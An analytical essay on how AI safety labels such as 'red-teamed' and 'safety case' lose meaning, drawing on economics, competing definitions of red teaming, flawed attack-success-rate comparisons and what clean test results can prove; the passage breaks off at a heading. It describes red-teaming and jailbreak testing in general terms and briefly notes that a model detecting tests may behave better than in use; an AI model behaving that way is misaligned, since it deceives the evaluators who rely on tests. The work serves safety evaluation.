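# Keeping AI safety terms meaningful when any developer can claim them

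## What safety labels are and how they lose meaning

A safety label is a word or phrase used to tell readers that somebody did safety work on an AI system, or that the system has some safety property. Four are common. "Red-teamed" means that people tested the system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system pursues what its developers or users intend. "Responsible scaling" means that a developer promises to match its precautions to the growing abilities of its models. "Third-party evaluated" means that somebody outside the company has tested the model. These definitions are loose because, for most uses, no law or standard sets what a developer must have done before using the words. Almost any developer can therefore call a model red-teamed, whereas European and American law restricts who may call food organic.

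Safety labels appear in a few kinds of document. Developers usually publish a model card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. Some companies call theirs a system card, because customers use the model together with its filters and tools. A frontier safety framework is a policy that names the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Press releases and launch posts summarize a long card in a sentence or two, and most people who read anything about a model's safety probably read that summary.

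Those who rely on these documents include companies deciding whether to buy access to a model, software firms building products on one, regulators, journalists, and engineers choosing an employer. Hardly any of them took part in the tests, and most cannot repeat them. A hospital that buys an AI note-taker may be two or three contracts away from the people who tested the model inside it.

### What a reader would need to know

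Take an invented claim of the usual sort: "Model X was extensively red-teamed by independent third parties before release."

Two companies could both say that outsiders extensively tested their model before release. One might give eight specialists in biology and computer security six weeks with the finished model, switch the filters off for them, agree on a test plan in advance and let them publish what they find. The other might pay three freelancers to spend an afternoon typing into the ordinary chat window of an early version, then file their notes. Neither company would clearly be lying, because "extensively" doesn't specify an amount of testing, freelancers are outside the company, and their testing took place before release.

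To tell the two apart, a reader needs answers to six questions:

1. Who tested? A virologist and a general contractor will find different faults, and a tester who hopes for the next contract has a reason to be gentle.
2. Which version did they test? Developers often go on adjusting a model up to launch and after it, so the testers may have seen something that customers never will.
3. What access did they have, and for how long? Someone who can switch off the filters or retrain the model can find things that a chat window hides.
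4. Against what criterion? Unless somebody wrote down beforehand what would count as failure, every outcome is compatible with the label.
5. With what result? Red teaming is an activity. A model that failed every test was also extensively red-teamed.
6. Who checked the account? The developer's summary may differ from what the testers would have written.

From the Model X sentence a reader learns a little about who tested, and has to guess the rest.

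One precedent for checklists like this is X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers who claim that their paper reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. A user posting as Dan H described it in a comment under Scholl's forum post *Safetywashing* (2022). A questionnaire makes authors write something down, but a practised author can fill in any form without writing anything informative.

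### Three forms of dilution

Dilution means that a reader learns less from a label. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all developers did the work she expects "red-teamed" to mean, and that all of those developers use the label. If one in ten of the remaining developers also uses it, a labelled model has a 91% chance of having had the work. If half of the remaining developers use it, the chance is 67%. If all of them do, it is 50%, the same as the reader's estimate before she opened the model card.

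A safety label can lose meaning when its definition widens. Khlaaf and West (2025) give the example of "red-teaming" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether the defenders notice it and how they respond. In AI, the word has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then uses to adjust the safeguards. This doesn't require any defenders, so exercises that would not once have counted as red-teaming now do. Showing that a definition has widened in this way requires dated documents, with an older definition that excludes a practice and a later use that includes it.

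A label can also lose meaning when its definition stays the same but developers do less of the work it describes. For example, a developer might give Model X six weeks of outside testing and Model X2 only six days, then use the same sentence to describe the testing in both model cards. Evidence of this would be testing hours, numbers of testers and their levels of access across successive releases, or testimony from the testers themselves. A drop in hours alone is weak evidence, since automated tools may do in a morning what used to take people a week.

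A label can lose meaning even when the amount of work behind it stays the same. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes a similar case in European product law, where the Cyber Resilience Act ties the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, to security requirements. The paper argues that once attackers have AI agents, the same products can carry the mark under the same terms as before, but the security behind it disappears. Six weeks of testing might likewise provide less assurance about Model X2 than about Model X if X2 is much harder to test.

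The last form of dilution is an unreported basis, where the card contains the sentence about Model X but no information that answers the six questions. A reader can detect it by checking each successive card against the questions and counting how many go unanswered. Missing answers are poor evidence that the developer did little testing, because a developer that thoroughly tested a model's knowledge of pathogens has good reasons not to publish the details. But readers who never learn how many hours went into testing can't see that number fall, so an unreported basis also hides the other kinds of dilution.

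### The economic argument

Why would a label lose meaning if nobody sets out to cheapen it? Economists have had most of an answer for decades. It runs in four steps:

1. Buyers cannot inspect the safety of a model.
2. Safety words cost nothing to use.
3. Careful developers therefore gain little by using them.
4. So the label stops separating careful developers from careless ones.

This argument goes back to a paper about used cars. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) supposes that only sellers know whether a car is good or a "lemon", so both kinds must sell at one price. In its worked example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2,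 which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof observed more generally that when buyers judge by a group average, the returns on good quality go mainly to the group rather than to the seller who supplied it. In the same way, a developer that spends heavily on outside testing improves the reputation of "red-teamed" for everyone who uses the word, including its competitors. Good developers therefore drop the extra testing but keep selling their models, whereas in Akerlof's car market the owners of good cars stop selling.

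The second step draws on the theory of "cheap talk", which is talk that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff but can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a worker who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happier in the demanding job when her ability is high and in the easy job when it is low, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. A developer that wants customers to think its model is safe, whether or not it is, is in the same position as Sally in the second case.

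Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's will communicate in coarse categories, and that the talk becomes more informative as their interests move closer together. A simplified version of this model fits labels fairly well. Suppose the quality of testing is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and readers trust each model according to the average testing quality of all models with the same label. Each developer wants slightly more trust than its model deserves, by an amount *b*, but no more, because customers who overtrust a model have accidents and blame the developer. Two labels are available, "tested" and "extensively tested". A developer at the dividing line must be equally content with either, which puts the line at ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and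 the top 70% of developers use "extensively tested". When *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, and every developer uses "extensively tested".

So a label can gradually lose meaning even when no one lies outright and readers sensibly discount the claims they hear.

### Do the premises hold?

Whether buyers can check a safety claim depends on which safety term it uses. Economists distinguish goods that buyers can judge before purchase (clothes), goods they can judge after use (wine), and credence goods, which they may never be able to judge. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as those where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does, as with a car repair. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a second tradition that applies the term to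 claims about process, such as whether food is organic or whether tuna was caught without harming dolphins. "Red-teamed" is a claim of this second kind, because customers can't tell from the product whether the process was followed.

The premise is weaker for claims about how a model behaves. Large customers run their own tests, anyone can probe a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download, and everyday faults show up in use. But much safety testing is meant to find rare and severe failures, which mostly don't show up that way.

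Someone else might inspect products on the buyers' behalf. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a population of developers, users and two kinds of media. Good outlets pay to investigate, while bad ones give random verdicts. Good outlets alone can steer users to safe products and so push developers to make them. This fails when investigation or safe development costs too much, when the reporting is too noisy, or when most developers and users start out defecting. Even success can be followed by a cycle in which users stop reading the investigations once most products are safe and adopt everything, careless developers exploit them, and investigation becomes worth paying for again. This is a mathematical model, not evidence about actual journalism, but the cycle seems plausible for labels too, because people stop checking a word that has been reliable for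 years.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much information buyers need. Participants worked through three tasks, one of which was spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round, they chose whether to delegate the decision to an AI system from a pool that included some bad ones. Showing participants a system's accuracy score, but not a second score for the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems by enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. The benefit shrank where bad systems dominated. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten.

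This is encouraging for anyone who wants labels to work, since one truthful number had a considerable effect. But the experimenters supplied that number, so no seller could inflate it, and the study concerned accuracy, which is far easier to score than safety.

The claim that the words cost nothing is false if taken literally. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. Developers are somewhere in the middle, since a company that invented its outside testers would risk lawsuits, leaks and resignations. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. But these deterrents apply only to false statements, and a statement has to be definite before it can be false. A company could get into trouble for falsely saying "Eight outside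 specialists tested the final version for six weeks," but hardly for saying "Extensively red-teamed." The claim is therefore close to true for words that lack a fixed definition, and it stops being true as the definition tightens.

A defender of the labels could reply that a reputation for empty claims would hurt developers, because they release model after model to the same customers. Akerlof lists brand names, along with guarantees and licensing, among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because a brand gives disappointed customers a way to retaliate. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that AI companies with better reputations for safe development will probably find it easier to attract talent and customers.

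The reply is partly right, but it depends on customers finding out when they got less than the label implied. Akerlof's example of a brand is a highway restaurant chain, where travellers can judge the hamburger by eating it. With a label like "red-teamed", reputation gives developers much more reason to avoid accidents than to describe their testing accurately. An accident damages a developer's name whether or not its testing was thorough, and a developer that did no meaningful testing keeps its good name if it is lucky enough to avoid accidents.

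The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In a market for credence goods with 936 participants, they varied whether sellers were liable for providing sufficient quality, whether buyers could verify what they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed. Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor one and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little quality. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on goods whose quality shows after purchase, where reputation did help.

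Reputation ought to work better on AI developers than it did on the laboratory sellers, because developers are few and reporters follow them closely, while buyers in the laboratory could track only their own dealings. But those buyers did at least learn whether their purchase had solved their problem, and the buyer of a red-teamed model usually learns nothing about the red teaming. On balance, the result seems to count against relying on reputation alone, though it does not show that reputation is useless.

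The third step, that careful developers gain little, faces a different difficulty, because a careful developer can always say more. Theory predicts that where sellers can prove quality and disclosure is free, the best will disclose to stand out from the average, then the next best, and so on until buyers can identify the worst by their silence. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing the literature, report that this "unraveling" often stops partway in practice, with sellers disclosing selectively, burying bad news or adding complexity. They say that model cards also vary widely in how informative they are. Still, a developer that publishes its testers' full report provides something a careless rival cannot easily match. The economic argument is therefore about bare labels. It gives careful developers a reason to stop relying on a two-word label, but it gives no reason to think they will stop testing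 altogether, since testing also finds faults that they would like to fix.

A safety label that no longer separates careful developers from careless ones can do harm. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that a safety signal with nothing behind it is worse than none, because it moves risk onto the buyers and integrators least able to see it while the manufacturer meets its obligation on paper. This is true for readers who believe the label, and presumably more people believe an official mark than a press release. Sceptical readers who ignore the label lose only the information that a better one would have carried.

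### Three accounts of how safety language changes

The economic argument considers only whether developers use a word. Three groups of writers have examined the words themselves, and they disagree about why the meanings are changing.

Adam Scholl's July 2022 post *Safetywashing* compared misleading claims about AI alignment to greenwashing, the practice of presenting a company or product as kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing was an oil company that spends little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl argued that as AI alignment attracts money and attention, more people will have an incentive to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. The post's one AI example is a company that was training models to operate software tools of every kind and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl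 proposed the word "safetywashing" to make the behaviour easier to notice. The word may not have been new, since a commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. A similar post appeared on another forum in January 2023, and a later benchmark study used the word in its title.

Safetywashing, as Scholl describes it, does not require deceit. Some hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about water, and the signs probably do a little good; the suspicion is only that the hotels would care less if water were cheaper. An accusation of safetywashing also needs a baseline. An oil company's emissions can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI project is. People who work on bias in today's models and people who work on extinction risk each have grounds to say that the other group is misusing the word "safety". Without a baseline, "safetywashing"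 can become a name for safety work that the speaker thinks unimportant. Scholl's own example shows this risk, since Scholl had spoken to nobody at the company and was judging from its website.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on the technology. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. "Bullying" crept vertically when it came to include milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones, and horizontally when it spread to new settings such as offices and the internet. Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant definition in safety engineering, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with that definition, "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential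 risk, and vertically to include lowered mood and emotional dependence on chatbots. They attribute this to AI systems doing things older machines could not, such as keeping people company.

The paper takes no position on whether the broadening of "safety" is progress. It lists benefits, including a more complete view of risk and pressure on developers to specify which harms they mean, and costs, including quarrels within the field and the danger that the word becomes too broad to act on. It quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The paper compares selected texts with a selected baseline and doesn't count how often people use the word in each sense, so it shows that the broad uses exist but not how common they are. Their existence is enough to cause trouble for readers of model cards,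 because "We tested Model X for safety" might refer to insults, nerve agents or both.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have appropriated terms from safety engineering, such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming", keeping their prestige but changing their meaning. Their best example is "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument has to meet a threshold that someone else has already set. Engineers express some such thresholds as Safety Integrity Levels, the strictest of which allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when the target should come first. Other AI safety cases rest on claims such as a model not causing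 "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe.

Khlaaf and West blame the lack of any publicly agreed limit on AI risk. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths per million people per year, and elected bodies and regulators argued over such figures. No comparable figure exists for AI, so developers set their own. Khlaaf and West's criticism is strongest for the military uses they write about, where established standards apply and the officers responsible for managing risk may read "safety case" as a sign of compliance with them. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model on the day of its release, when nobody knows all the uses people will find for it. They would answer, as an engineer would, that a model can be called safe or unsafe only for a defined use. It is less clear what they think a developer should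 write until those uses are known.

The two papers are more compatible than they seem. Fearnley and Habli describe how "safety" has come to cover more kinds of harm, while Khlaaf and West describe how the term no longer requires practices such as stating failure rates and specifying the setting of use.

### When a change of meaning is legitimate

Technical terms often move between fields, and their meanings usually change when they do. Cybersecurity took "red team" from military exercises. AI testers could not follow the cybersecurity definition exactly even if they wanted to, because a language model has no guards to surprise. Khlaaf and West concede that stress-testing with unusual inputs, another engineering practice, is probably closer to what AI developers had in mind. Fearnley and Habli add that keeping to the old sense of "safety" could leave real harms without a name. If a chatbot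 worsens someone's depression, it seems unreasonable to say this is not a safety problem because the standards for industrial control systems did not foresee it.

This objection is correct, and it defeats any argument that AI developers misuse a word merely because engineers used it differently first. But it doesn't show that the word hasn't been diluted, because dilution depends on how much a reader can learn from the word now. A word is diluted when it loses its old definition without gaining a new one. If everyone in AI agreed that "red-teamed" meant at least 200 hours of adversarial probing of the release version with its filters switched off, the term would be far from its cybersecurity sense, but readers would learn a great deal from it.

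Even when a term borrowed from another field has a clear new definition, readers from that field will keep taking it in the old sense for a while. A procurement officer who spent twenty years on power stations will assume "safety case" means what it meant there until somebody tells her otherwise, and only the developer knows which sense it intended.

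## What "red-teamed" means and what it can show

The term "red team" changed meaning more than once before AI developers adopted it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams to challenge its own side's assumptions.

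Computer security borrowed the term "red team" from the military. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. A modern security red team may target an organisation's buildings and staff as well as its computers. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Nine months later, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models fail, in a contest that the White House co-hosted. The challenges included making a model give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

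CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted soon afterwards that the contest made AI red teaming look like a matter of typing prompts. That view leaves out security problems such as theft of the model. A model could withstand a month of hostile prompting and still be easy to steal because its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

### Three attempts at a definition

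President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set out the US government's definition of AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Testers would often work with the developer and under controlled conditions, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in full. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, pointed out that the wording neither required testers to act as adversaries nor limited them to security flaws.

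The industry's definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition is also broad, but in a different way. Because it includes capabilities, a test of how much a model knows about chemistry can count as red teaming even if nobody tries to get round a safeguard.

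CSET has never offered a definition as short as these. In 2023 it argued for a shared definition covering both safety and security, and it described red teaming as only one phase of testing. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports on a workshop where participants from universities, government and companies generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some testers and researchers disagree. The participants also acknowledged that no best practices exist.

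If a company gives three contractors a checklist and asks them to note whenever a chatbot is insulting, that is probably red teaming under the executive order, and arguably under the Forum's definition. It is not red teaming under the view that prevailed at CSET's workshop, because nobody is playing an adversary. Despite these differences, none of the definitions would help a reader of the Model X sentence, since either eight specialists with six weeks or three freelancers with an afternoon could satisfy all of them. The definitions set no minimum for hours, access or expertise, and don't require anyone to decide beforehand what counts as failure.

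### Penetration tests, benchmarks and capability evaluations

Readers can confuse red teaming with several other tests that developers run. A developer might worry that Model X could help someone make a pathogen. In a penetration test, security experts would look for vulnerabilities in the company's computers, including those that hold the model. With a fixed benchmark, the developer would give Model X the same few hundred questions as every other model and count the bad answers. In a capability evaluation, the developer would measure how much information about pathogens Model X can provide, preferably with its refusals disabled. In a red-team exercise, a virologist would pose as someone with a harmful purpose, read each answer, and try a different approach when one failed.

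The boundaries between red teaming and other kinds of testing are blurry in practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, describes red teaming as trying to go beyond model benchmarks by imitating real attacks on the whole product. CSET observes that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Developers can keep different kinds of testing separate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming in biology under its own heading, apart from automated evaluations and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

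If a capability evaluation finds nothing, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. A clean red-team result is more ambiguous, because the model may lack the capability or may have it behind safeguards that held. This difference matters if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, since only a model without the capability would remain harmless.

### What companies did under the name, and what they left out

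Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed public accounts of six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the models at DEF CON. The exercises had little in common beyond being called red-teaming. Some companies ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Some chose experts and set few limits on their time, some hired crowdworkers by the task, and some used one language model to question another. These choices affected the findings. Crowdworkers with a time limit kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

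Only three of the six cases included published examples of the harmful behaviour. One developer released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. Companies usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming may be useful to companies internally, but that presenting it to the public as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They could study only what companies chose to disclose, so their evidence is much stronger on the lack of reporting standards than on the quality of the testing.

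By 2025 critics had shifted their focus from the vagueness of red-teaming to its scope. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers test a finished model and neglect everything around it. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from inception, where the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, to retirement. CSET makes a narrower version of this point. An app may pass data between a language model, a search engine and a weather service, and testing the model alone won't reveal faults in those connections.

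CSET's version seems right, and a developer could act on it now. The larger programme is harder to endorse as a definition of "red-teamed". Asking whether a product should exist is a good habit, but if the term could refer to a meeting about that question, readers of a model card would learn even less from it than they do now. The term's military origins don't settle what it should mean either, for the same reason that cybersecurity's older usage doesn't.

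CSET also points out that red teaming, however broad its scope, can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. People tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise about how safe the model will be. If testers find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on what they counted as a weakness and how hard they looked.

### Why attack success rates seldom compare

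Companies and researchers increasingly reduce red teaming to an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is the share of harmful requests that somebody got the model to fulfil, rather than, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that worked. They also note that researchers differ on how many tries each request gets.

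In one published comparison, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The researchers took one response to each request for the older attack. For the new one, they took 392, had a scoring program choose the most harmful, and counted a success if that response qualified as harmful. If a model responds harmfully 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 tries is about 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Researchers could therefore honestly report either 1% or 98% for the same model, depending on how many responses they took to each request.

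Both ways of counting are valid. The single-response figure describes what happens when someone asks once, and the other describes what a persistent attacker could get if nobody closed the account. Comparing one developer's single-response figure with another's best of 392 can mislead readers, and the labels rarely make the difference clear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

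Red teaming also requires deciding whether a response was harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automated judges from those papers score identical responses. On one set of 520 responses from a single model, the attack success rate was 1.9% under one judge and 7.7% under another. Some judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly hurt someone, which excludes a fake news story too unconvincing to fool anyone.

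Even the same grades from a single judge can produce different success rates, depending on the cutoff for success. One judge graded responses from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted every grade of 3 or above as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, as some papers do.

Using one judge for everybody doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. Suppose two models each respond harmfully to half of all requests. On Model A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. On Model B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, and reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, and the models are equally dangerous, yet Model B looks clearly worse. Something like this happened in the experiment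 by Wan and colleagues. Their human labels showed little difference between two models, but one judge found the first more vulnerable and another found the second more vulnerable. (Only the latter gap was statistically significant after correction.)

The test prompts may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a large study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

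The numbers still have some value. Six of the eight judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other, and all eight found one of the two attacks far stronger. A big difference on the same test, with the same counting rule, is probably meaningful, though a small difference between two companies' model cards probably isn't. The experiment was also limited because it used two fairly old open models and human labels from one person.

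### What 520 harmless responses prove

Suppose a developer gives Model X 520 harmful requests (the number in AdvBench, a popular public set), once each, and every response is harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a reader can calculate how much evidence such a result provides.

Let *p* be the harm rate, the share of requests like these to which the model responds harmfully. The chance of 520 harmless responses in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is no higher than 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. When none of *n* requests gets a harmful response, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which here gives 0.58%.

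The bound tells a reader which rates she can more or less rule out. To see how far the result should change her mind, she needs to compare two possibilities. Say that a risky model has harm rate *p*₁ and an acceptable one has a lower rate, *p*₀. A clean result multiplies the odds that Model X is the risky kind by the likelihood ratio:

((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean that the reader learned nothing from the test, and a ratio closer to 0 is more reassuring. The table shows the results for 520 requests when the risky model is twice as harmful as the acceptable one and the reader initially thinks the two are equally likely.

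| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean result, risky model | Chance of a clean result, acceptable model | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is risky, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

For common harms, the clean result is strong evidence. A model with a 1% harm rate should have produced about five harmful responses in 520, so getting none is surprising. Even one harmful response would have favoured the acceptable model. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of harmful responses is about 0.5, so we would expect a clean result from either model. Even if the alternative were a model that never responds harmfully, the ratio at 0.1% would be only 0.59, so the evidence is not weak just because the table compares similar rates.

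Rare harms matter because models get many requests and attackers can keep trying. A model that responds harmfully once in a thousand tries will do so about a thousand times across a million such requests. An attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts at the same odds has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer could use more requests, but the number needed grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. Kaur calculates that when comparing a 1% rate with a 0.5% rate, it takes 458 requests for a clean result to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. It takes about 4,600 when both rates are ten times lower, and about 46,000 when they are a hundred times lower. If a developer can send at most 100,000 requests, a clean result could not even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000.

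All these figures assume that the requests are independent. Real test sets often contain groups of near-identical requests, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the requests come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 520 requests provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1%. The calculation also assumes a judge that never misses a harmful response. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one widely used classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labelled harmful. At that miss rate, the bound of 0.57% rises to about 1%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and real attackers may ask for other things in other ways.

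Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones improves the evidence more than adding prompts does. Suppose an expert campaign would draw out harmful behaviour from 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 requests to match this one campaign in distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original, even though both versions succeed against 90% of risky models.

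These percentages are illustrative. To use the method, a developer would have to estimate them, for example by trying the campaign on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The developer would also have to count trials honestly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. And a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which weakens any clean result. A count of prompts is at least easy to understand, but thousands of automated prompts do not necessarily show more than a few days of testing by a good virologist, and for rare harms they may well show less.

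### What developers report behind the word

The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes four red-teaming exercises by its members, so it is a useful baseline for how much companies were willing to disclose in 2023.

| Exercise | Testers | Time | Access and version | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside researchers and professionals | Not given | Early versions, some with unfinished safeguards | OpenAI reduced many of the risks; some remained |
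| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 20 staff, then more than 50 | Weekly sprints in the second round | The raw GPT-4 model, then the product with safeguards | New risks in the second round |
| Anthropic, biology | "Top biosecurity experts", number not given | More than 150 hours over six months | A private interface without the public safeguards | Expert-level knowledge, frequent only in some areas |
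| Google DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | Not given | A dialogue version of the model | About 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies |

Each row is far more informative than "extensively red-teamed", but no two contain the same kinds of information. A reader trying to find out whether GPT-4 or Claude was tested more thoroughly would have to compare a number of people with a number of hours.

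OpenAI's 2026 *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This kind of comparison tends to hold up against the objections above, since one company tested both models on its own set and the gap is large. Comparing the 91.5% with another developer's figure would be much riskier. The score also measures refusals, which may or may not track harm.

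The same document gives less detail about red-teaming itself. It refers to a continuing programme of "internal and external red-teaming", but that sentence doesn't say who the testers were or how long they had. In the system card, OpenAI also mentions checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work, and new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. The checks show that OpenAI fixed known problems, but only the new rounds could find unknown ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some from real use and some from human red-teamers.

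Anthropic's cards are clearer about what testers were attacking. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it reports both tests of the model's cyber abilities and internal and external red teaming of its cyber *safeguards*. Specifying the safeguards is helpful because Anthropic sells the same model with different ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two current products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections in biology and cybersecurity. "We red-teamed the model" could therefore refer to either product.

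The card for the 5.2 models also describes an exercise in which experts worked on scientific problems with Mythos. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can learn something from these figures about the testers, the time and the outcome, although the participants' own estimates are soft evidence. But the experts were using the model to help them achieve something, so the exercise is closer to a capability evaluation than to red teaming. Mowshowitz, a commentator who broadly agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological risk, objected that the company hadn't made clear what higher number would have changed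 that decision. Without that information, readers can compare scores across models but can't tell how close any model came to failing.

Such gaps seem to be normal. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The calculations above require both numbers, and any developer that ran the test already has them.

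### Two hard cases

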